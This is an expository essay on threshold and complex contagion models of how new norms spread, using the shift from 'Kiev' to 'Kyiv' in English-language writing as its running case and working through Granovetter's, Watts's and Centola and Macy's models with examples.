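# Threshold and complex contagion models of how new norms become common in text

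## What does it mean for a norm to spread?

Threshold and complex contagion models describe mathematically how a practice spreads through a population when people's readiness to adopt it depends on how many others already have. In *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, Ye and Zino (2024) count the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model among the works that helped make such mathematics respectable in the social sciences. Researchers use these models to explain why a new practice can stay rare for years and then quickly displace the old one, and why many new practices never do. Written language is convenient for studying such changes because books and news articles are dated and their words are easy to count.

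The English name of Ukraine's capital is a recent case. For most of the twentieth century English writers used "Kiev", which comes from Russian; most news organisations now write "Kyiv", which comes from Ukrainian. Grammarphobia's *The battle for ‘Kyiv’* (2022) gives the dates. Ukraine made "Kyiv" its official spelling by law in 1995. The US Board on Geographic Names, which sets place names for the federal government, approved "Kyiv" as the preferred form in 2006 but still allowed "Kiev" until June 2019. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, switched in August 2019, the *New York Times* that November, and Agence France-Presse in January 2022, by which time the new spelling was almost universal in Western newsrooms. The English-language press therefore made little use of the spelling for twenty-four years after Ukraine made it official, then mostly adopted it in under three.

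An Atlantic Council commentator wrote in 2019 that few had adopted the spelling before 2014 but many had since, and that it might have reached its tipping point, the level of adoption beyond which further adoption sustains itself. That may be right, but the dates of adoption alone cannot show it, because newsrooms that respond to the same outside pressure will switch at about the same time even if they ignore each other. In this case, Ukraine's foreign ministry had been campaigning for the change since 2018, and the Board's decision came two months before AP's.

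### What people do, expect and approve of

To say what spread in this case, we need to know why people went along. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2017) classifies shared behaviours by why people follow them, and she first asks whether people would still do the same thing if others did not. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. Bicchieri calls a shared habit like this a custom, which continues without any expectations about others.

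Some behaviour depends on expectations about other people. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. These others are a person's reference network, the people whose conduct or opinion matters for the decision. For a newspaper's copy editor deciding on a spelling, the network is probably other newspapers and a few stylebooks.

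A convention is a shared practice that people follow mainly to coordinate with others, and empirical expectations are enough to sustain it. Bicchieri's example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. It went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to stay on the left while expecting everyone else to be on the right. Sweden's government could change every Swedish driver's expectations in one day, but Ukraine's 1995 law on the spelling "Kyiv" gave an editor in London no reason to expect other editors there to change.

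From here on, "norm" means a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others both to follow it and to approve of following it. Someone who breaks a norm can face anything from slight displeasure to severe punishment. Ye and Zino also see enforcement as the main difference between norms and conventions, but they use the two words interchangeably in their models, reasoning that the value of either depends mostly on how many people have adopted it. The same practice can be a custom in one population, a convention in another and a norm in a third.

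An attitude is a person's own favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, and a value is something a person thinks worth pursuing whatever others do. Fairness can be a norm for people who are fair as long as others are, and a value for people who would stay fair even if cheating were widespread. Bicchieri reports that general attitudes predict behaviour weakly, if at all, although attitudes towards the specific behaviour predict it better. For example, a family may prefer to keep a daughter in school and still marry her off young, because the neighbours do so and would think badly of a family that did not.

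An observer also cannot infer a norm from behaviour alone. Bicchieri's earlier *The Rules We Live By* (2006) points to people who claim to support a norm in public but break it in private. It also retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to return. The Ik plainly had a norm of returning favours, yet a visitor would have seen hardly anyone do so.

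### When a new word marks a new value

The people who adopted "Kyiv" explained their reasons unusually clearly, and the reasons differ. AP cited Ukraine's status as an independent country and said that many Ukrainians associate the old spelling with Russian and Soviet rule. It kept the traditional English names of Rome, Moscow and Warsaw, and "chicken Kiev" for the dish. The decision seems to be based on a value, respect, though AP also noted that governments and other media had been moving to "Kyiv" for a decade.

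The volunteers who maintain the time zone database, a list that computers use to work out local time, took a different approach. They kept the label "Europe/Kiev" until August 2022. Eggert (2022), in *2022b release of tz code and data available*, announced the new label, explaining that "Kyiv" was now more common in English, and left other Ukrainian place names in their old spellings because English practice had not demonstrably changed for those. Wollman (2022), a contributor to the project's mailing list, argued that only the usage of English speakers decides what is correct English, and that no state has authority over it. When Leskiv (2022), in *Change Request*, asked the list to rename the zone, one member replied that he had earlier agreed with keeping "Kiev" because the English-language media used it, and that he now supported the change because they no longer did. He was following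 a convention based only on an empirical expectation.

The switch from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" also involved a normative expectation. The Atlantic Council commentator observed that people who kept using "Kiev" now risked being accused of outmoded thinking. A writer who switched to avoid that accusation was following a norm, and may have had no opinion about Ukraine.

Bikelienė (2023), in *The Pronunciation of the Capital of Ukraine in English-Speaking Media*, leans towards the political reading. In 72 recordings from news channels and vlogs made between 2014 and the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, speakers used the Ukrainian form 9.7% of the time. In 83 recordings from the invasion to the end of April 2022, they used it 56.6% of the time. Such a large jump in a few weeks suggests that the name had become a way of taking sides. But Bikelienė did not ask speakers for their reasons,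 and she allows that someone who says "Kiev" may be speaking out of habit.

Bicchieri's own remedy is to ask people directly what they would do if most of those around them did otherwise. Newspaper archives don't contain their answers. A rising count of a new word is therefore good evidence that wording has changed, but much weaker evidence that values have. This holds even where campaigners meant the wording to express a value, as W.E.B. Du Bois did when he pressed newspapers to capitalize "Negro". WHYY's *AP changes writing style to capitalize ‘b’ in Black* mentions his campaign.

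### Curves, networks and two kinds of contagion

An adoption curve plots the share of a population that has taken up a practice against time. When a new practice replaces an old one, the curve is usually S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top. If people learn the practice from one another, adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from, speeds up when there are many adopters and many people still to persuade, and slows again when hardly anyone is left.

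Ye and Zino illustrate the S-curve with the Spanish adverb for "only". Writers spelled it *solo* at the start of the nineteenth century. *Sólo*, with an accent, quickly overtook it at the end of that century and stayed ahead for about a hundred years, until usage swung back in the 2010s. Each replacement took far less time than the stable period before it. Ye and Zino suggest that the convenience of American keyboards may explain the return of *solo*. If so, some writers dropped the accent without copying anyone, and usage still followed an S-curve.

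Population totals also don't show who is in contact with whom. A social network is the people in a population and the ties between them, where a tie is any link through which one person can influence another. A cluster is a group whose members' contacts are mostly in contact with each other too, such as a village or a close circle of colleagues. Networks vary widely in shape. Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026), in *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, contrast neighbourhoods, which have dense local ties, with online follower networks, where a few accounts have enormous numbers of links and most have few. Friendships inside an organisation are mostly local, with a few ties between distant groups.

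Wedding rings show how a practice can be uniform within a group but differ between neighboring groups. Ye and Zino note that in most European countries the great majority of people wear the ring on the same hand, but which hand varies by country. In the Netherlands it varies by religion, with Protestants wearing it on the right and Catholics on the left.

The word "contagion" covers two ways a practice can spread along social ties. In simple contagion, one contact with an adopter can be enough, and each further contact adds an independent chance. News of a job vacancy spreads this way, because a person needs to hear it from only one acquaintance. If each contact succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* contacts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 10%, one contact gives a 10% chance, two give 19% and three give about 27%, so each contact adds a little less than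 the one before.

In complex contagion, adoption depends on reinforcement from several adopters. Joining a protest against an authoritarian government is a standard example. A person with one friend who is going may stay home, because the risk is real and that friend could be reckless. If four friends are going, the protest looks safer and more legitimate, so the third or fourth friend may decide the matter even if the first had no effect alone. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must adopt before that person does.

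It is not obvious whether a new spelling spreads by simple or complex contagion. A blogger might copy "Kyiv" after seeing it once, while an editor might wait until several rival papers had moved. Lorenzetti and colleagues give reasons why observers find it hard to tell the two apart. Similar people tend to be connected (homophily), so friends often adopt the same thing at the same time without influencing each other. The burden of complying also differs from place to place, and the shape of a network can speed up or slow down either kind of contagion until it resembles the other.

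### Four shares that are easy to confuse

"Most people now say X" can refer to any of four quantities.

| Quantity | What one would count |
|---|---|
| Share of people who hold a view | Answers given in private, with nothing to gain or lose |
| Share of people who express it | What people say or write where others can notice |
| Share of new text (the flow) | Words or documents written in a given period |
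| Share of all available text (the stock) | Everything still available, old and new |

What people think and what they express differ whenever expectations are strong. People voice approval they do not feel and keep quiet about convictions they think others would dislike. Expression also varies with the medium. NPR, the American public radio network, began to write "Kyiv" in 2019 but adopted a pronunciation closer to the Ukrainian one only in January 2022, according to NHPR's *Kyiv or Kiev?* (2022). In thirteen of Bikelienė's pre-invasion recordings, the speaker said "Kiev" while the accompanying text read "Kyiv", and the reverse happened once.

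Measuring a norm's spread by counting words in the flow of text gives most weight to the people who write most. It also includes choices that individual writers didn't make. When the *New York Times* changed its house style from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" in November 2019, the spelling changed for all its reporters at once, whatever each of them thought. Norms also spread at different speeds in different kinds of text. Wollman (2020) checked Google's Ngram data, which track words in printed books over time, and found that "Kyiv" was gaining on "Kiev" but was still less common, although much of the daily press had already switched. By his reading of the same data, "Beijing" had passed "Peking" in edited English by about 1980.

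The stock changes more slowly still, because old pages stay online. Wollman was replying to a rough count by Paul Eggert, who coordinates the time zone database. In August 2020, a year after AP's switch, Eggert's web search returned about 48 million results for "Kyiv" and 108 million for "Kiev", so the new spelling made up about 31% of the total. Eggert called the check quick and dirty, and the "Kiev" count mixes old pages with new ones by writers who had not yet switched. To isolate the effect of age, suppose that writers produce the same amount of text every year for twenty years, all with the old spelling, and then all switch overnight. A year later, the new spelling makes up 100% of the flow but just under 5% of the stock. If no text is deleted, it takes another nineteen years to reach half of the stock.

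A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The text it learns from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, is called its training corpus. Developers gather most of the corpus from text that already exists, so how often a new usage appears in it depends largely on that usage's share of the stock of existing text.

### Whether, and how fast

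The models start from a population in which nearly everyone follows an established practice and a few people have taken up an alternative. Researchers use them to predict whether the alternative will take over and how long that will take. These are separate questions, and Lorenzetti and colleagues say they want to move attention from how quickly a new norm spreads to whether it will spread at all. In 2006, it was unclear whether the spelling "Kyiv" would ever spread beyond official documents. By the end of 2019, the question for the English-language press was mainly how quickly it would spread. Early adoption does not guarantee that a practice will take over, since it can fill one cluster and stop there. A practice that eventually takes over can also look like a failure for decades. The models usually predict the share of people who adopt a practice, whereas researchers working from an archive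 can count its share of words.

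## How do individual thresholds produce sudden change, or none?

Newspaper editors might each have a rule for when to adopt a new spelling. One might switch first, another once a tenth of the other papers have, and a few only when nearly all have. Whether the spelling takes over depends on how many editors have each rule, not just on what the average editor prefers. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) develops this idea for any choice between two options where the advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others choose each. The main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Granovetter also suggests applying the model to strikes, voting, migration, birth control in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture.

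In Granovetter's terms, a person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. People with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, will act alone. A threshold describes what someone will do, which may differ from what that person thinks is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither approved of crime nor much wanted to commit any. Their thresholds for stealing a car were low because they would have lost status by hanging back, so they joined in once others had.

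### The curve and the diagonal

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the population whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have adopted by step *t*. Everyone whose threshold is at or below *r*(*t*) will have adopted by the next step, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

If 60% of a crowd has joined after two steps, the people who have joined by step three are those with thresholds of 60% or less. A step is the time people take to notice what others have done and respond, which might be a minute in a riot or some months among newspapers.

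Adoption stops changing when *r* = *F*(*r*), which is called an equilibrium. On a square graph with the present level of adoption along the bottom and the next step's level up the side, both from 0 to 100%, *F* is a curve that never falls from left to right. The next level equals the present one along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, adoption grows at each step by the vertical distance between the two, and where it lies below, adoption shrinks, provided that people can drop out. If a population starts with no adopters, adoption grows until the curve first meets the diagonal and then stops, however high the curve rises further along.

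Suppose adoption rests at an equilibrium *r*\* and an accident raises it by a small amount *e*. The next level is *F*(*r*\* + *e*), or roughly *r*\* + *F*′(*r*\*)*e*, where *F*′(*r*\*) is the slope of the curve at that point. Each step therefore multiplies the disturbance by the slope, so the equilibrium is stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1 (Fontanari, 2026, *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*). On the graph, the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below at a stable equilibrium, and from below to above at an unstable one, which is the tipping point.

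For example, if thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the curve crosses the diagonal at just under 1%, about 14% and practically 100%, with slopes of about 0.2, 2.3 and 0. Without an outside push, adoption stops at just under 1%. If a push raised it to 15%, practically everyone else would follow without further pushing, but after a push to 13%, adoption would fall back to just under 1%.

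Granovetter adapted thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of residential segregation gave each household a threshold for leaving a neighbourhood as others of its own colour left. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) traces the phrase "tipping point" to this work. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* applied the same reasoning to applause, jaywalking, daylight saving time and attendance at faculty seminars. Schelling smoothed people's preferences into a curve, as above, and looked for every equilibrium. His main finding was that there can be several. If the members of a seminar come only when they expect enough others, the same group can fill the room for years or leave it empty for years. Granovetter asked where a population ends up when no one is taking part at first, and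 found that a slight change in the mix of people can greatly change the outcome.

### Crowds that are almost the same

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, one with a threshold of 0 other rioters, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first rioter and the riot ends there, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He concludes that we can't safely infer what individuals want from what a group does.

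The same thing happens with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, which is more realistic than a neat row. Granovetter keeps the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varies only the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just beyond that value. By his formula, a standard deviation of 12 leaves about 4% of the crowd rioting and one of 12.5 brings in practically everyone, although the share of instigators rises only from 1.9% to 2.3%. Still wider spreads lower the result towards 50, because more people have thresholds that no crowd could meet.

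The graph shows why adoption jumps suddenly. When the spread of thresholds is below the critical value, the curve dips under the diagonal near the bottom left, and adoption stops there. At the critical value, the curve just touches the diagonal at about 6%. Above it, the curve clears the diagonal, and adoption continues until almost everyone has joined. Granovetter gives this geometric explanation but admits that he has no obvious sociological one.

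Chance also affects who turns up, and a random crowd is very unlikely to have the mix of thresholds needed for everyone to join a riot. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and each crowd is a random sample of 100. Granovetter calculates that about 37% of crowds contain no instigator, and about 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%, so about half produce no rioters or one. Fontanari has since worked out the exact odds of stopping at each size. With one guaranteed instigator and evenly spread random thresholds for everyone else, the average final share in a crowd of *N* is about √(π/(2*N*)), or roughly 13% for 100 people and 1.3% for 10,000.

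Repeated attempts partly make up for this. If each crowd has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a town where one crowd gathers has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city where ten gather has only a 35% chance, even if people in both places are equally angry. Likewise, a new norm that has failed in several groups may succeed in the next without any change in people's attitudes.

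### Why adoption can crawl and then jump

The same graph gives the speed of change. When the curve only just clears the diagonal, adoption has to pass through a narrow gap, and because growth per step equals the height of the gap, it slows almost to a halt there. Let *g* be the height at the narrowest point and *x* the distance from that point. Close by, the gap is about *g* + *ax*², where *a* measures how sharply the curve bends away. Crossing a short stretch d*x* takes about d*x*/(*g* + *ax*²) steps, and adding up all the stretches gives

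number of steps ≈ π/√(*ag*).

The delay therefore grows as one over the square root of the gap, so a gap a hundred times narrower takes ten times as long to cross. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, derives this law for continuous time, and Canela, Alsedà and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification*, show that it also holds for rules applied step by step, like Granovetter's. Mathematicians call the slow stretch a ghost because it occurs where an equilibrium has just disappeared.

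A follow-up to Fontanari's paper with the same title, by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), contains a case simple enough to work by hand. A share *s* of the population adopts whatever others do. Everyone else has a threshold from a hump-shaped distribution with *F*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, so that

*r*(*t* + 1) = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³), where *r* stands for *r*(*t*).

The curve touches the diagonal when *s* is exactly 1/9, or about 11.1%, at an adoption level of 25%. With *s* at 12.1%, adoption reaches about 20% after three steps, then takes eleven more to reach 30%. It is 40% at step 20 and 97% at step 28. With *s* at 11.2%, the slow passage takes about a hundred steps, and at its slowest point adoption grows by less than a tenth of a percentage point per step. With *s* at 11.0%, adoption stops permanently at about 22%.

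An ordinary survey could not distinguish growth of a tenth of a point from a complete halt. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a norm has failed, because a norm that will eventually take over can look much the same for most of its history. It isn't evidence that the norm will succeed either. Very long delays of this kind are probably rare. In the example, the passage takes more than a hundred steps only if *s* is within a tenth of a percentage point above the critical value, and few real populations will be that close.

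### Hidden preferences and surprise

A more common reason for a long quiet period is probably that thresholds are slowly falling. Granovetter treats them as fixed during a single episode, such as a riot, but people's views and circumstances change over years. We can model this by letting the average threshold drift down in the earlier bell-shaped distribution with a spread of 10.

| Average threshold | Level at which adoption settles |
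|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 23% | 1.6% |
| 22% | 2.6% |
| 21.5% | 4.0% |
| 21% | nearly 100% |

While the average threshold falls from 25% to 21.5%, at least 96% of people go on behaving as before. When it falls another half point, nearly everyone adopts the new behaviour. Someone counting adopters would see a small group grow slightly and then suddenly jump in size, and might look for a dramatic cause just before the jump. There may be none, because most of the change in people's readiness happened earlier, when it hardly affected their behaviour.

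The economist Timur Kuran used models of this kind to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. His term "preference falsification" means publicly expressing a preference one doesn't hold because of how others would react. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists Kuran's 1987 paper on why populations resist changes of policy and his 1989 paper on the Iranian revolution of 1979. The same mechanism can account for both resistance and revolution. Each person who hides a dissenting view makes dissent look rarer, which leaves other people's thresholds unmet and keeps the old order in place. Once a few people dissent openly, dissent looks more common, which meets other people's thresholds and leads them to dissent too. Outsiders can't predict the change because they would need to know views that people have reason to hide.

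Granovetter describes a related case in which people have already adopted a practice but hide it. Women in a village may use family planning secretly because they fear being known as one of a few who do. Enough of them may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but the neighbours don't act because they don't know. Publicity could then start a cascade (a chain of adoptions, each setting off the next) without changing anybody's mind.

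Kuran's account is hard to test after the event, because people have as much reason to claim the new view once it is dominant as they had to hide it before. Published text helps little, since it would show the jump but hardly any of the drift before it. During the twenty-four years when the English-language press mostly ignored "Kyiv", the spelling may have been passing slowly through a narrow gap. It seems at least as likely that it was stuck at a low equilibrium until events from 2014 onwards lowered editors' thresholds.

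### When people watch their contacts

Granovetter also considered crowds in which friends have more influence than strangers. He imagines a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting. The man knows 20 people there, 15 of them rioters. If each friend counts twice, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friendship can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's team simulated a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and gave friends extra weight, the most common result was a single rioter, because each person might not give enough weight to the one before them.

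In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts modeled a network in which people see only their own contacts, and most people have few. Each person adopts when the share of their contacts who have adopted reaches a threshold φ. Someone with *k* contacts will adopt after a single contact does if φ is at most 1/*k*, and Watts calls such people vulnerable. With a threshold of 18%, for instance, anyone with five contacts or fewer is vulnerable. Everyone else needs more than one contact to adopt first. As *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) explains, one early adopter can set off a cascade across the network only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that spans it and the early adopter has a link to that cluster.

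If people have similar numbers of contacts, the condition is roughly that φ must be less than one divided by the average number of contacts, according to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). Extra contacts therefore make it harder for a norm to spread, because one adopter is a smaller share of each person's contacts, whereas they help a disease spread. As the average number of contacts approaches the limit, cascades become rarer but larger, until they stop happening. They are rare because few early adopters are connected to the vulnerable cluster. Once that cluster has adopted, however, well-connected people have several adopters among their contacts, so they adopt too and influence many others, which makes the cascade large. In such a network, a long run of failures is little guide to how far the next success will spread.

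People probably watch both their contacts and the wider world. An editor may follow three or four rival papers closely and also have a rough idea of what the press as a whole is doing. *Reference to Global State and Social Contagion Dynamics* (2021) models people who respond to both. When people respond only to the total number of adopters, adoption doesn't spread from a handful of early adopters far below the tipping point. When they also respond to their contacts, small local cascades can add up until the total passes the tipping point, and adoption then speeds up everywhere.

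### Are such fragile outcomes realistic?

In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out that plausible bell-shaped threshold distributions in Granovetter's model usually lead to almost nobody acting or to everybody acting. In reality some people will never join, so Wiedermann and colleagues divide the population into *A* people who certainly act, *C* who act if enough others do, and a remainder who never act. If *R*(*t*) is the number acting at step *t*, then *R*(*t* + 1) = *A* + *C* · *F*(*R*(*t*)). Adoption can now settle at 60% or 70%, as it does for many real practices, but sudden jumps still occur. This is a clear improvement for modelling norms that leave a population permanently divided.

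A more serious objection is that real people don't apply exact thresholds, so a missing person with threshold 1 shouldn't matter much, because somebody with threshold 2 might throw a stone early. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested this by making each decision partly random. When *L*% of the group has joined, a person with threshold *T* takes part with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>0.2(*T* − *L*)</sup>). This probability is 50% when *L* equals *T* and about 12% when *L* is ten points below *T*. People can also drop out after joining. On average, they depart from the strict rule about 3% of the time.

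Macy and Evtushenko then drew 100 random groups of 100 people from Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 and a spread of 12.2. Under the strict rule, a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part and the rest failed, so the outcome was close to unpredictable. With a little randomness, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, so randomness in individuals made the group more predictable. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in only about ten steps. Randomness helped far less in groups of 10, where the standard deviation of the outcome across groups was still 21 percentage points after 100 steps, against 27 under the strict rule.

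This answers the objection for large groups near Granovetter's critical point, but a rough calculation suggests that it moves the fragile region instead of removing it. Randomness of this size has the same effect as varying each person's threshold randomly with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combined with the original spread of 12.2, that gives a total spread of about 15, well past the critical value. A group with an original spread of about 8 would now be near it. Macy and Evtushenko found a second unpredictable region, among groups that would reliably fail under the strict rule because they have too few instigators. In these groups, someone occasionally acts before their threshold is reached and starts a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko never found a cascade that failed because of randomness in individual decisions but would otherwise have succeeded.

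Making the population larger doesn't completely remove the fragility either. Ishikawa and Fontanari prove that when thresholds are exact and the share of unconditional adopters is right at the critical value, about half of all populations stall near 25% and the rest go on to full adoption, however large they are. Large populations are this fragile only very close to the critical value, while small ones are fragile over a wider range. Some norms depend on small populations. For example, a few news agencies and stylebooks have great influence over newspaper spelling, and the results for 10 people may be a better guide to such a group than those for 1,000.

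To tell whether a real population is close to sudden change, researchers would have to measure its thresholds, which is difficult before people act. Granovetter suggests inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopted, then relating them to personal characteristics to predict what will happen elsewhere. He reports a 1977 test by David Dozier, who had data on the month in which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds in 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When personal characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to 100% accurate. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could only have been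 recorded after the women had begun to adopt.

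## Does a new norm need repeated exposure to spread?

An editor who has seen "Kyiv" ten times in the same rival newspaper has had ten exposures to the spelling but only one source for it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) bases its definition of complex contagion on this difference. Repeated exposure to the same contact can help a simple contagion spread, but in a complex contagion only exposure to additional adopters helps. A network that spreads news quickly may therefore spread a norm poorly.

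### Two rules on a ring of sixteen people

Suppose that *x* of a person's contacts have adopted. Under simple contagion, where each contact succeeds with probability *b*, the person adopts with probability

1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*x*</sup>.

Under complex contagion with a threshold of θ contacts, the probability is

0 if *x* < θ, and 1 if *x* ≥ θ.

Now suppose 16 people, numbered in order, form a circle, and each has ties to the two nearest people on either side. Persons 1 and 2 have already adopted the practice. With a threshold of two, person 3 adopts at the first step, because 1 and 2 are both contacts. Person 4 is tied to 2 but not to 1, and so must wait for 3 to adopt. The same happens in the other direction, so two more people adopt at each step and the practice covers the ring in seven steps. Under simple contagion with *b* at 100%, one contact always suffices, so persons 3 and 4 adopt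 together and the practice covers the ring in four steps.

Replacing the tie between 2 and 3 with one between 2 and 10, on the far side, creates a long tie, a link between people who have few or no contacts in common. Under simple contagion, person 10 adopts immediately and starts a second outbreak, so the practice reaches everyone one step sooner. With a threshold of two, person 10 has only one adopting contact and does not adopt. Person 3 has also lost one of the two adopting contacts they needed, so the practice has to spread the other way round. Replacing the tie between 1 and 16 with one between 1 and 8 closes that route too. Six people then have one adopting contact each, but nobody has two, so nobody else adopts.

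| Ties replaced | Steps to cover the ring, one contact enough | Steps to cover the ring, threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| One | 3 | 12 |
| Two | 2 | never |

### Why one source may not be enough

Granovetter wrote in 1973 that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through acquaintances than through close friends, because acquaintances link circles that otherwise have little contact. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed that a few long ties are enough to bring everyone in a highly clustered network within a few steps of everyone else. Centola and Macy accept both results for diseases and job news, but doubt that they hold for behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial. They give four reasons why people might wait for several sources before adopting such behaviour.

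One reason a new norm may need repeated exposure to spread is that the benefit of joining can depend on how many have already joined, as in a strike. Repeated exposure can also add credibility. Doctors were reluctant to use new treatments until they saw colleagues using them, and a strange story sounds less like an invention when several people tell it. Seeing others adopt a norm can also make it seem legitimate. People who adopt a new style of dress early risk being shunned as deviants until enough others wear it. Finally, excitement or anger can build in a gathering as people respond to one another.

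Legitimacy is probably the most important of these for norms, since people follow a norm partly because they expect others to approve. One adopter shows that the new behaviour is possible, but it takes several to suggest that it is acceptable. If a person's adopting contacts all know each other, that person may also expect approval from them as a group. For a new spelling, credibility may matter more, because an editor who sees it in only one paper could take it for a mistake.

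If people need several sources, a practice can pass from one neighbourhood to another only over a wide bridge, a set of several overlapping links between the two. Centola and Macy calculate how wide it must be. With a threshold of *a* contacts, the first person to adopt in the new neighbourhood needs *a* ties to the old one. The next needs only *a* − 1, because the first newcomer now counts as well, and so on down to one. The total is

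*a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1)/2.

That makes three ties for a threshold of two, six for a threshold of three and ten for a threshold of four. On a ring where everyone has *z* contacts, neighbouring groups share at most *z*(*z* + 2)/8 ties. With four contacts each, the maximum is three, which is just enough for a threshold of two, so replacing any one tie breaks the chain, as it did in the example. With ten contacts each, the maximum is fifteen, which leaves twelve spare at the same threshold. Some of the spare ties can become long ones without stopping local spread, and if enough of them happen to connect the same two places, they form a shortcut.

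Centola and Macy's simulations on larger networks showed the same balance. They placed 40,000 people on a grid with eight contacts each and replaced a growing share of the local ties with random ones. At a threshold of two, replacing very few ties had no effect, and replacing somewhat more sped up adoption. Beyond a critical share, the practice went from almost always spreading to almost never spreading. The critical share was about 10% on the grid, but only about 0.1% on a network with a few very well-connected people and many poorly connected ones. The well-connected people did not prevent this failure because their contacts still needed a second source.

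Wide bridges can also carry a practice in only one direction. Suppose two people in group A have ties to Beth in group B, and a third person in A has a tie to Beth's friend Carl. With a threshold of two, a practice common in A spreads to Beth and then to Carl, whose two adopting contacts are Beth and the third person in A. A practice common in B does not spread to A, because each of the three people in A has only one contact in B. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, simulated spread on many artificial and real networks and found that such one-way paths become more common as people need more reinforcement. They also found that practices needing a lot of reinforcement tend to spread from the edge of a network towards its best-connected members. Two communities in regular contact may therefore influence each other very unequally, even if no member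 is more persuasive than any other.

### A test with an online health forum

In 2007 Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested whether wide bridges are needed. Such a test is difficult in ordinary life because of homophily, and because close-knit friends also tend to live near each other and care about each other. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, avoided these problems by building the networks himself. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each one six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not write to their buddies, but they received an email whenever one of them registered for a new health forum, which nobody outside the study could see or join.

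Centola assigned people at random to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered kind, a participant's buddies were often each other's buddies. He made the random kind by rewiring the ties to remove this overlap, while keeping everyone's number of buddies the same. He ran six matched pairs, with 98 to 144 people per network, and started each network with a single adopter. After three weeks, an average of 53.8% of people in the clustered networks had registered, against 38.3% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

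The individual records point to reinforcement as the cause. People were significantly more likely to register after two buddies had registered than after one, and a third buddy raised the chance by a smaller amount. Further buddies had no clear effect, perhaps because few participants had more than three buddies who registered. Reinforcement also seemed to make people more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one message came back to the forum, compared with over 30% of those who received two messages and 40% of those who received three.

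This is good causal evidence that clustering can help a behaviour spread, but it is also evidence against a strict threshold of two. Each network began with one adopter, whose buddies each received one message. Under a strict threshold, nobody else would have registered in either kind of network, but over a third of the people in the random networks did. A second source made these participants more willing to register, but many didn't need one.

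Centola's experiment tested the spread of a behaviour without a norm attached, because registering for a forum is easy and anonymous buddies could not approve or disapprove of it. He expects more demanding health behaviours, such as dieting or vaccination, to depend even more on clustered networks, which is a reasonable guess but goes beyond what he measured.

### When people sometimes adopt early

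The strongest reply to the case for clustering is that some people don't wait for a second source. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that long ties speed up even complex contagion if people occasionally adopt below their threshold. Its model adds links between randomly chosen people to a ring like the one above, with *n* people and a threshold of two.

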